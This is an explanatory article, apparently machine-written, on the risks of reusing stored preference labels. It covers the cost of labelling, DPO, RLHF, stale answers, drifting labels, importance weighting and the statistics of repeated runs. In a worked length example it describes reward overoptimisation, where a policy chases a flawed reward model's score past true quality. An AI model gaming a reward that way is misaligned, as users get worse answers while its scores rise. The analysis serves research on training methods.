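# Risks of reusing stored preference labels across many training experiments

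## What is scored once and reused, and why developers do it

A preference label records how a person, or a program standing in for people, rated a piece of text. It may be a score, a rank or a plain good/bad tag. Developers use these labels to steer language models towards text that people want and away from insults, leaked addresses or sloppy code. Producing labels takes money or computing time, so developers usually save them with the text and reuse them. They do this when training later models and when running sweeps, in which they train the same model many times with different settings (such as the learning rate) and keep the best run.

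Tomek Korbak, who led the main study of a method called pretraining with human feedback, made the economic case for reusing labels in a 2023 forum comment. Another reader had objected that tagging an entire training corpus looked expensive. Korbak replied that the cost of annotation is constant and can be spread over many runs, and that once the labels exist, a sweep costs no more than a sweep of ordinary pretraining. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the more familiar way to train an assistant, lacks this advantage because each run has to compute its rewards afresh. Korbak's claim holds up well for pretraining with human feedback, but how far it applies to other methods depends on where the scored text came from.

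### Pretraining with human feedback

Ordinary pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, including plenty that nobody would want the model to write. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, changed this stage so that the model still reads the bad text but learns to keep it apart. Their best version, conditional training, works like this:

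1. Split every document into segments: sentences for prose, lines for computer code.
2. Run a scorer over each segment and save its score.
3. Choose a threshold. Insert a "good" token before each segment that scores at or above it, and a "bad" token before each of the others.
4. Train on the whole corpus, tokens included, with the usual next-token objective.
5. To generate text, start the model off with the "good" token.

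The model learns what toxic sentences look like, but it learns them as text that follows a "bad" token. The researchers left a random 1% of segments untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability. For prose, they also blocked both the "good" and "bad" tokens during generation so that the model could not switch itself from one kind of text to the other.

Korbak and colleagues used simple scorers. They measured toxicity with Detoxify, a 124-million-parameter classifier of online comments. For personal information, they counted details such as names and addresses with a detector that combines pattern matching and a small language tool. For Python code, they counted violations of Python's style guide. The models they trained were also small, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training data. Samples from the model trained with ordinary pretraining had an average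 toxicity probability of 0.0141, and conditional training reduced this to 0.0011.

They also tried four other ways of using the same kind of score. Filtering drops documents whose average score is too low. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens in low-scoring segments. Reward-weighted regression gives high-scoring segments more weight in the loss, and advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the model's own estimate of the score. They swept learning rates and batch sizes separately for each method, and ran further experiments that applied the scores only late in training. None of this requires scoring the corpus again. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) follows the same pattern, using safety scores to identify unsafe text and inserting a warning tag at random positions amounting to 5% of the text's length.

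### What the labels cost

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the rule of thumb for estimating this kind of computation, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for scaling-law methods, still uses it. Reading one token with a model of $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training on the token also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about $4N$ more, for a total of about $6N$.

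Over a corpus of $D$ tokens, then, a scorer with $M$ parameters costs $2MD$ operations and one training run costs $6ND$. If $k$ runs share the labels, labelling adds this fraction to the cost of each run:

$$\frac{2MD}{6ND \cdot k} = \frac{M}{3Nk}$$

In the toxicity experiment, the scorer and the model each had 124 million parameters. Scoring the corpus takes about $8 \times 10^{17}$ operations and one training run takes about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$, so scoring adds about a third to the compute of a single run. Reusing the labels across 30 runs reduces this to about 1.1% per run, whereas scoring the corpus again for every run would add the full 33% each time. Model size matters as much as reuse, since the same scorer used once for a model of 6.9 billion parameters would add only 0.6%.

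A more careful, itemised count in *DAiSy* (2026), a paper on choosing pretraining data, gives nearly the same answer. For a 124-million-parameter model, it lists $2.85 \times 10^8$ operations to read a token and $8.55 \times 10^8$ to train on it. The ratio is exactly a third because the count treats the backward pass as two forward passes. A third is probably too high for Detoxify, because the count includes a large final layer that assigns a probability to each of some 50,000 possible next tokens, which a classifier doesn't need. Removing that layer from the reading count brings the ratio nearer a quarter.

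Counting operations can understate the computing resources that labelling needs, though. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a pretraining corpus and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models. They sent only documents containing suspicious keywords to a classifier, and estimated that it used 0.83% as many operations as training. But the whole filtering job occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half. That is roughly 2,900 chip-hours, or 18% of the approximately 15,600 used for one training run. Part of the job was a keyword search on ordinary processors, so some of the H100s may well have sat idle, but the developer still had to reserve them.

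Labelling can even take more compute than training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored every document in their corpus for harmfulness with a classifier, then had a second language model write a short comment, averaging about 53 tokens, for each of 51.4 million documents. Writing is slower than scoring because a model generates tokens one at a time. The comments took about 13,000 chip-hours, while a full training run of their 3-billion-parameter model took 6,300. Three of their five variants at that size used the comments, so each variant's share of the annotation compute was equal to 69% of a training run. About 186 runs would have to use the same comments to reduce that share to the 1.1% in the earlier example.

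The overhead that Korbak calls "constant" stays constant only while the corpus, the scorer and what it measures all stay the same. When Minder and colleagues wanted to test other kinds of comment, they had to generate new ones. Their pilot set of 10 million comments took 2,631 chip-hours to generate, over three times the 790 for the smaller training run that used it, and they repeated the generation several times with variations.

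A developer who keeps the raw scores, and not just the good/bad tags, can change the threshold later with almost no extra computing. This is useful because the best threshold depends on how much computing is spent on training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share of a corpus to keep grew roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.14 on one corpus and 0.25 on another. At $10^{23}$ operations, the predicted best shares were the top 10% of the first corpus and the top 30% of the second. A developer who had saved only whether each document was in the top 3% in a small experiment would have had to score everything again, even though the scores themselves had not changed.

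### Comparisons in which one thing varies

Experimental control may be a better reason to reuse preference labels than cost, the reason people usually give. Suppose a researcher trains two models with different learning rates and collects new labels for each. If one model turns out better, either the learning rate or the labels could be the reason. Using the same labels in both runs rules out the labels as the explanation.

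Minder and colleagues built their five variants from the same documents in the same order. Even for the variant meant to exclude all harmful documents, they kept those documents in the batches and switched off the training signal on them, so that every batch still matched its counterpart in the other runs. This makes a difference between two of the models hard to attribute to data order.

Fresh labels can also differ from old ones even when the judge and its instructions stay the same. The same team used a language model to judge the quality of the written comments, and measured its agreement with human reviewers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With the same model and instructions, kappa could vary by about 0.13 between attempts. By comparison, some 50 revisions of the instructions raised it from 0.37 to 0.55 in total. A researcher who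 relabelled before every experiment would add run-to-run noise of that size to each comparison.

Research on reward models, which are trained to score texts in a way that predicts human preference, benefits similarly. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose storing embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts, and training small reward models on them. The large model then processes each text only once. They argue that this reduces the computing needed for the research, makes it easier to reproduce, and allows fairer comparisons between reward models. They support this by reproducing earlier work on combining several reward models.

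Experiments that reuse the same labels also share the errors in them. When Minder and colleagues had a stronger model re-examine 975 documents that their classifier had put in the most harmful category, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign. These errors affected every variant that relied on the scores. The variants can still be compared fairly with each other, but conclusions about "harmful documents" are really about the documents the classifier flagged.

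### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

Most assistant training starts from a different kind of label. A developer gives a model a prompt $x$, has it write two answers, and asks a person which is better. The prompt, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ together form a preference pair.

To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden quality, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that people choose between two answers with probability

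$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the better answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard procedure from here. The developer takes a language model, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and trains this reward model $r_\phi$ to make the recorded choices likely, by minimising

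$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the stored pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, which is the usual name for the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi$ over answers. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximise

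$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy before reinforcement learning began. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved, in units called nats, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers and keeps it near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason implies that a reward model is reliable only over a limited range.

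Korbak's argument about compute fails for RLHF because the answers are sampled from the current policy ($y \sim \pi$). Each run generates its own answers, which change as the policy changes, so they can't be scored in advance. If the reward model is as large as the policy, scoring adds about $2N$ operations per answer token to the compute used to generate the answer, and each new run has to repeat the scoring.

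Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the writing of new answers. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the policy which maximises the penalised objective for a reward $r$ has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which nobody can afford. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

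$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

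Minimising the DPO loss makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Every answer in the formula comes from the stored file, and a developer can also compute the reference model's probabilities once and save them. DPO's costs are therefore much like those of pretraining on a labelled corpus, and a sweep over $\beta$ or the learning rate needs no new labels.

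### Labels on fixed text, labelled answers and frozen reward models

Developers reuse three different things, often calling them all "preference data". The first is a set of scores on a fixed body of text. The second is a set of model-written answers, with labels marking which are better. The third is a frozen reward model, whose weights stay fixed while developers use it to train or judge other models.

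| Training method | What the developer reuses | New answers written during training |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training, filtering, reward-weighted regression | Scores on a fixed corpus | None |
| Reward-model training | Labelled pairs of answers | None |
| DPO | Labelled pairs of answers | None |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | A frozen reward model | At every step |

Scores on a fixed corpus do not become outdated just because the policy changes, since they depend only on the text and the scorer. If a sentence from a web page gets a toxicity score of 0.9, that score is the same whether the model in training has 124 million parameters or a thousand times as many. The model is trained to predict this text given its tags, so the training objective never depends on what the model itself would write. The scores can still be wrong, as the audit of the harmfulness classifier showed.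 They can also become outdated through label drift, when people's judgments of the same text or their guidelines for judging it change, but a new model does not cause either problem.

Labelled pairs differ from a training corpus, even though DPO appears to use them in the same way. The label on a pair may remain correct, but the pair was useful because it compared answers that the policy was likely to give. If a later model would write neither answer, the label provides no comparison between the answers that model would write. This is answer staleness, and relabelling the old answers would not fix it. The original DPO recipe from Rafailov and colleagues calls for pairs sampled from the reference model, but they noted that in practice people would like to reuse public datasets, whose answers often come from some other model. Where that model is unavailable, they advised training the reference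 model on the preferred answers first, which reduces the mismatch without removing it.

Unlike a file of pairs, a frozen reward model can score any answer, including those of a model that did not exist when the reward model was trained. But it also scores answers unlike anything in its training data, and nothing in the score shows that it is a guess. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for whatever scores highest.

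Even pretraining with human feedback uses a frozen reward model for evaluation. To measure a finished model, Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from it and scored them with the same scorer that had labelled the corpus, and they chose some of their settings partly on the results. This scoring adds little computation, because the samples have at most 128 tokens each and total less than 0.02% of the tokens in the corpus. Stored labels reduce the computation needed for a sweep, but choosing the best settings still depends partly on the frozen scorer's scores for new text that has no stored labels.

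## Theory: why labels from an old model mislead a new one

A stored preference pair records two events: a policy wrote two answers to a prompt, and somebody then chose between them. The probability of finding a particular pair in the file is a product, with a factor for the prompt, a factor for each answer and a factor for the choice:

$$P(x)\;\cdot\;\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_l \mid x)\;\cdot\;P_{\mathrm{then}}(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x)$$

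Answer staleness affects the answer factors and label drift affects the choice factor, so either can happen without the other.

### Stale answers, drifting labels and inaccurate reward models

Suppose a developer collected pairs last year from a policy that wrote answers of about 100 words, and the current policy writes answers of about 600 words. The stored answers are stale because no label compares two 600-word answers.

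Now suppose the policy hasn't changed, but the guidelines have. Annotators used to be instructed to prefer medical answers that open with a warning to see a doctor, and now they are instructed to treat such warnings as padding. In this case, called label drift, the stored answers still match what the policy would produce today, but some of their labels are wrong under the new guidelines.

A frozen reward model trained on the 100-word answers has to extrapolate when it scores 600-word ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that good predictions on the old distribution of answers don't guarantee good behaviour on the distribution the optimised policy produces. This loss of accuracy affects reinforcement learning and has the same cause as answer staleness, which affects DPO directly.

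### The inconsistency argument

It is tempting to think that a large enough file of old pairs would solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that it generally would not. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training chooses the reward model's weights to minimise its loss on answers from the old policy.
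2. No choice of weights reproduces human preference exactly.
3. The policy moves during training, so it now writes answers with a different distribution.

Let $\theta^\circ$ be the weights with the lowest expected loss on old answers, and $\theta^*$ the weights with the lowest expected loss on current ones. A reward model that can't be right everywhere has to make errors somewhere, and training puts them where they cost least, which is on answers that the old policy seldom wrote. Once the policy starts writing those answers, the same errors become expensive. By the definition of $\theta^*$,

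$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta^\circ) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta^*)$$

Collecting more old pairs brings the trained weights closer to $\theta^\circ$, not to $\theta^*$. After the first policy update, the standard reward model is therefore statistically inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data would not bring its weights to the right value. Because the policy is trained with this reward model, even unlimited labels and unlimited training may not lead to the best policy.

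The argument shows that a gap can exist but not that it is large, because the inequality permits equality. The gap's size depends on how badly the reward model fits human preference and how far the policy has moved. The policy moves toward high-reward answers, and as in the derivation of DPO, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this fact to treat the reward model's accuracy on the new policy as an exponentially weighted prediction problem on the old one. Answers that the reward model overrates get some of the largest weights.

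### A worked example with answer length

Suppose quality depends only on length. With $L$ the length in hundreds of words, let true quality be

$$r^*(L) = L - \frac{L^2}{8}$$

Extra words improve a response up to 400 words and make it worse after that. The old policy's response lengths follow a bell curve centred on 100 words with a standard deviation of 50. The reward model can only represent the relationship between length and reward as a straight line.

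The slope of true quality is $1 - L/4$, which is 0.75 at $L=1$, so a straight line fitted to the old pairs has a slope of about 0.75. It ranks practically every old pair correctly, because for two answers to be ranked wrongly their average length has to exceed 400 words. A held-out test set from the same policy would give it an excellent result. Adding a constant to make the line agree with true quality at 100 words (constants don't affect rankings) gives these scores:

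| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 3.125 |
| 600 | 1.5 | 4.625 |
| 800 | 0 | 6.125 |

At $L=6$ the true slope is −0.5, while the reward model's is still 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer a 650-word answer to a 550-word one 38% of the time, but the reward model predicts 68%. Training a policy against this reward model improves true quality up to 400 words. After that, true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

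The strength of the KL penalty determines how far the policy moves from its starting point. If answer lengths follow a bell curve and the reward rises linearly with length, the best policy under the penalty has the same bell curve shifted up by $0.1875/\beta$ hundred words. With $\beta = 0.1$ the average answer grows to about 288 words, which is an improvement. With $\beta = 0.0375$ it grows to 600, well past the best length. The stored labels are identical and correct in both runs. A developer who compares the two runs and picks the one with the higher reward-model score will pick the worse policy.

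A million more pairs from the old policy would only estimate the slope of 0.75 more precisely.

### If the reward model could represent human preference exactly

The argument changes a great deal if some choice of weights does match human preference. Those weights are then best for every distribution of answers, so $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$ coincide and more old data does help. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a strong version of this for a broad class of statistical models. ("Covariate shift" means that the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same, as in answer staleness.) Ordinary fitting on old data, with no correction at all, is then the best possible method up to a constant factor. Its excess error on the new inputs is of order

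$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of old examples, $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how much information the old inputs carry about the parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much errors in those parameters matter on the new inputs. The error goes to zero as $n$ grows, though a large shift makes this slow. In one of their examples, a linear regression with $d$ standard-normal inputs, moving the centre of the inputs by a distance $a$ changes the numerator from $d$ to $d + a^2$. With 10 inputs and a distance of 10, the same accuracy takes 11 times as many examples.

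The length example shows the same thing. With an $L^2$ term, the reward model can represent true quality exactly, so it can learn the curve from short answers alone. But the curve is hard to detect from answers near 100 words. The developer would need roughly 30,000 old pairs to establish that lengthening a 600-word answer makes it worse, with the estimated slope two standard errors below zero. About 140 fresh pairs from a policy writing 600-word answers would establish this equally well.

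Researchers differ on whether real reward models can represent human preferences exactly. Ge and colleagues think that very large models come close to an exact fit, because they can represent almost any relation. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preference generally lies outside what the reward model can represent. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) support a position in between in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* They analysed a family of methods that ranges from straight lines to very flexible functions, and showed that the fit converges to the best available approximation under the training distribution. Flexibility shrinks the gap between the best approximations under the old and new distributions, but a flexible model can still be unable to represent the true function, for instance when the model assumes smoothness and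 the function has jumps.

Human preference probably has features that a reward model can't capture. For example, a single score per answer can't represent two groups of annotators who want opposite things. The second premise is therefore very likely true in the strict sense, but we don't know how much it matters. Even where it matters little, the calculation with 30,000 pairs suggests that old data can be a very inefficient way to learn about new answers.

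### Importance weighting

If the reward model can't fit everything, a developer can at least make it fit the answers that now matter. Importance weighting does this without new answers or new labels. It multiplies the loss on each stored pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair than the old policy was:

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

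The prompt and choice factors cancel, leaving only probabilities that the two language models can compute. In expectation, the average weighted loss over old pairs then equals the loss over pairs from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model this way at intervals during reinforcement learning, since retraining after every policy update would take too much computation.

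In the length example, suppose the policy has moved from an average of 100 words to 150, with the same spread. Weighting changes the fitted slope from 0.75 to about 0.625, which is what fresh pairs would have given, but a few heavily weighted pairs then dominate the fit. A common estimate of the effective number of pairs is $n$ divided by the average squared weight. In this example the average squared weight is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the 278,496 training pairs that Ackermann and colleagues had would be reduced to an effective 38,000 or so. If the policy has moved to 600 words, the divisor is $e^{200}$, which is too large for any set of old pairs to be enough.

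Language models reach such extremes quickly because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 1.05 times as likely as the old one did, the ratio for the whole answer is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If both answers in a pair have this ratio, the pair's weight is about 300 million. If the per-token ratio is 0.95 instead, one answer contributes a factor of about 0.00004, and the pair effectively disappears from the data.

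The error bound shows what this does to accuracy. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights from importance-weighted training on $N$ pairs, $W$ the largest importance weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on a pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta^*) \;\leq\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

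$\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the reward model could fit pure noise in $N$ examples. It and the last term both shrink as $N$ grows, so the weighted fit, unlike the ordinary one, converges to $\theta^*$.

But $W$ multiplies the whole bound. With 278,496 pairs, 95% confidence and no reweighting ($W=1$), the last term is about 0.005 times $C$. With $W = 17{,}000$ it is nearly 90 times $C$, which makes the bound useless because the excess loss can't exceed $C$. Reducing that term to a tenth of $C$ would take about 200 billion pairs. Even with a small $W$, the bound only compares the reward model with the best one of its kind, which may itself be poor. Ackermann and colleagues also note that training with corrected reward models needn't lead to an optimal policy.

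Leaving the reward model unweighted doesn't avoid the problem of large ratios. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the average error of an ordinary reward model on the current policy's answers:

$$\text{error on new answers} \;\leq\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\cdot\;\text{root-mean-square error on old answers}$$

The first factor is the root-mean-square size of the ratio between the new and old distributions. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's typical error on old answers is 0.1. For the bell curves in the length example, the bound then exceeds 1 once the average length has moved by about 107 words. This is a worst case and the true error may be far smaller, but the old test result no longer rules out a large error. Tang and colleagues also split the factor into one part for prompts and one for answers, so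 stored data can become unrepresentative because users start asking about different things, even if the policy stays the same.

To keep the weights manageable, developers can flatten them by raising each to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\eta = 1$ applies the full correction and $\eta = 0$ applies none. In between, the reward model converges to the best fit for an intermediate distribution that neither policy produces. Flattening makes the estimates vary less from one sample to the next, but the reward model is no longer guaranteed to reach $\theta^*$.

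Ackermann and colleagues used $\eta = 0.001$ in their language-model experiments, which turns a weight of 17,000 into 1.01. They also mixed some of the new policy's probability into the denominator, which caps the weight at 10 before flattening and at about 1.002 after it. They suggest that $\eta = 0.001$ roughly corresponds to averaging the ratio per token, but averaging over their 106-token answers would mean a power of about 0.01, so their weights are flatter than a per-token average would make them. In the length example, when the policy has moved to 600 words, $\eta = 0.001$ changes the slope from 0.75 to 0.749, but the correct value is −0.5. Their method beat standard RLHF in experiments, but the theorem can't explain why, because it covers only unflattened weights.

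In practice, the developer must also know the probability that the old policy gave to each stored answer. This is easy for a company that kept the model but often impossible for a public dataset with answers from many models. An earlier method, weighted preference optimisation, avoids this requirement by using only the new policy's probability. Ackermann and colleagues show that this adjustment is correct only if the old policy was equally likely to write every answer, though they still found it a useful improvement on DPO.

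### Label drift

Label drift, a change in the probability that a person makes a given choice, is hard to measure because people sometimes reverse their choices even when that probability hasn't changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Three days is a short time for tastes to change, so most of the disagreement is probably noise. Detecting drift therefore requires comparing agreement over a long period with agreement over a few days. A developer who relabels a year-old sample and finds 68% agreement has no evidence of drift.

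There is little evidence of actual drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that most data on how people judge AI come from a single moment or from systems that were also changing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed people's answers to moral questions over several sessions and trained models on the earlier answers. For one group of participants, the models' error rate rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant in three of four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. This is real drift, but it was found in the moral choices of a subset of people and may not carry over to judgments of chatbot answers.

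The main theory of training under drift comes from Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. They let the reward in the Bradley–Terry model depend on time, so that $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y,t)$, and they adapt DPO to aim for preferences at the present time $T$. Each pair's usual DPO loss gets a weight that falls with the label's age:

$$\gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

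With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label loses half its weight about every 14 time steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The method needs a date on every label, but many stored files don't include dates.

Their guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, meaning that it scores answers with a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. Features and weights have bounded size, and a technical condition picks out one set of weights where several would express the same preferences.
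- The ideal weights may change suddenly or gradually, but their total movement over the $T$ steps is at most $B_T$, a number the developer knows.
- The reference policy's answers vary in every feature, so that the data contain some information about each.
- Every time step contributes a number of pairs between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.

The regret is the gap in expected present-day reward between the best policy and the trained one. With $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, Son and colleagues prove that it is at most of order

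$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Without drift, the usual rate is $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound then takes 4 times as much data, whereas under a fixed amount of drift it takes 16 times as much. The last assumption also ties the number of pairs $n$ to the number of time steps, so collecting more data means covering a longer period. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The theorem is reassuring only when total drift grows more slowly than the square root of $n$.

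A learner that keeps collecting comparisons can cope with faster change in preferences. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, studied a learner that repeatedly picks two of $K$ options and observes which one wins. When preferences vary by a total of $V_T$ over $T$ rounds, their algorithm's total regret is of order $V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which they prove is the best possible. Average regret per round goes to zero as long as total variation grows more slowly than $T$. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but collecting fresh labels clearly has a benefit that reweighting old ones lacks.

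Son and colleagues tested their method on artificial drift. In a small synthetic problem with 20 pairs at each of 100 time steps, preferences rotated during the middle third of the period and stayed fixed otherwise. Ordinary DPO did worst at predicting preferences at step 101. Discounting pairs by age kept accuracy above 80% for values of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. Discarding all pairs outside a recent window worked about as well in the end, but it needed more training steps and was more sensitive to the choice of window.

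They then trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, on three datasets:

- Survey questions whose labels moved gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting gave over 60% accuracy on current preferences, against about 55% for standard methods. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference.
- Chatbot answers labelled by one reward model before a change point and by another afterwards. Discounting made little difference when up to 70% of the labels differed between the two reward models, and helped a lot when nearly all of them did and the change was recent.
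- Harmlessness data whose labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. With a gradual switch, discounting improved accuracy by over 10 percentage points.

In the strongest cases of sudden change, the advantage reached about 20 points. With no drift, discounting matched ordinary DPO. These results support the method for large changes, but reversing more than 70% of labels is extreme drift. In the harmlessness experiments with a sudden change, Son and colleagues also chose $\gamma$ with a formula that uses the date of the change, which a developer would rarely know. They measured how well the trained models ranked pairs, but not the quality of the text the models generated.

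Discounting by age also treats all old labels as equally unreliable. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) argues that drift is usually partial. A user who starts to prefer detailed explanations to short ones still wants them to be accurate, and a uniform discount discards what the old labels showed about accuracy. The paper's alternative raises uncertainty only in the respects where recent predictions have been surprisingly wrong. In simulated drift with 1,500 users and 21 language models, it beat discounting and sliding windows by 3 to 10 points. But it learns from new feedback after every answer, so it can't correct a fixed file of labels.

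Importance weighting for answer staleness does nothing about any of this, because it assumes that the choice factor cancels. If preferences have changed, the correct weight has an extra term:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_l \mid x)} \;\cdot\; \frac{P_{\mathrm{now}}(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{then}}(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x)}$$

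Suppose the policy hasn't changed, but people who used to prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time now do so 30% of the time. The policy ratio is 1, so importance weighting leaves the data unchanged. The correct weights would be 0.43 for stored labels that favour A and 2.33 for those that favour B. The developer can't work out these weights from either language model's probabilities, and can only get them by asking people again.

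Discounting labels by age is an equally poor remedy for answer staleness. If every stored pair came from the same old policy, the reward model still trains only on 100-word answers, even when the newest labels get more weight. Discounting can help when the newer pairs happen to come from newer policies, but then the benefit comes from the fresher answers.

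## The statistics of using one set of labels for many runs

A label can be wrong from the start, even without drift or a change of policy. Reusing it adds to the damage by an amount that depends on whether the developer averages the runs, picks the best one or starts each new run from the last.

### Repeating a run with new seeds

Suppose a developer trains $K$ models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, and the scorer that produced the labels then rates each finished model. Each rating misses the model's true quality by some error with variance $s^2$. Part of that error is the same in every run because the scorer is the same, and the rest varies with the seed. If the errors of any two runs correlate at $r$, the error in the average rating has variance

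$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

More runs shrink only the second term. As a fraction of $s^2$, the variance is:

| Runs | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At $r = 0.6$, fifty runs are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and no number of runs is worth more than 1.7.

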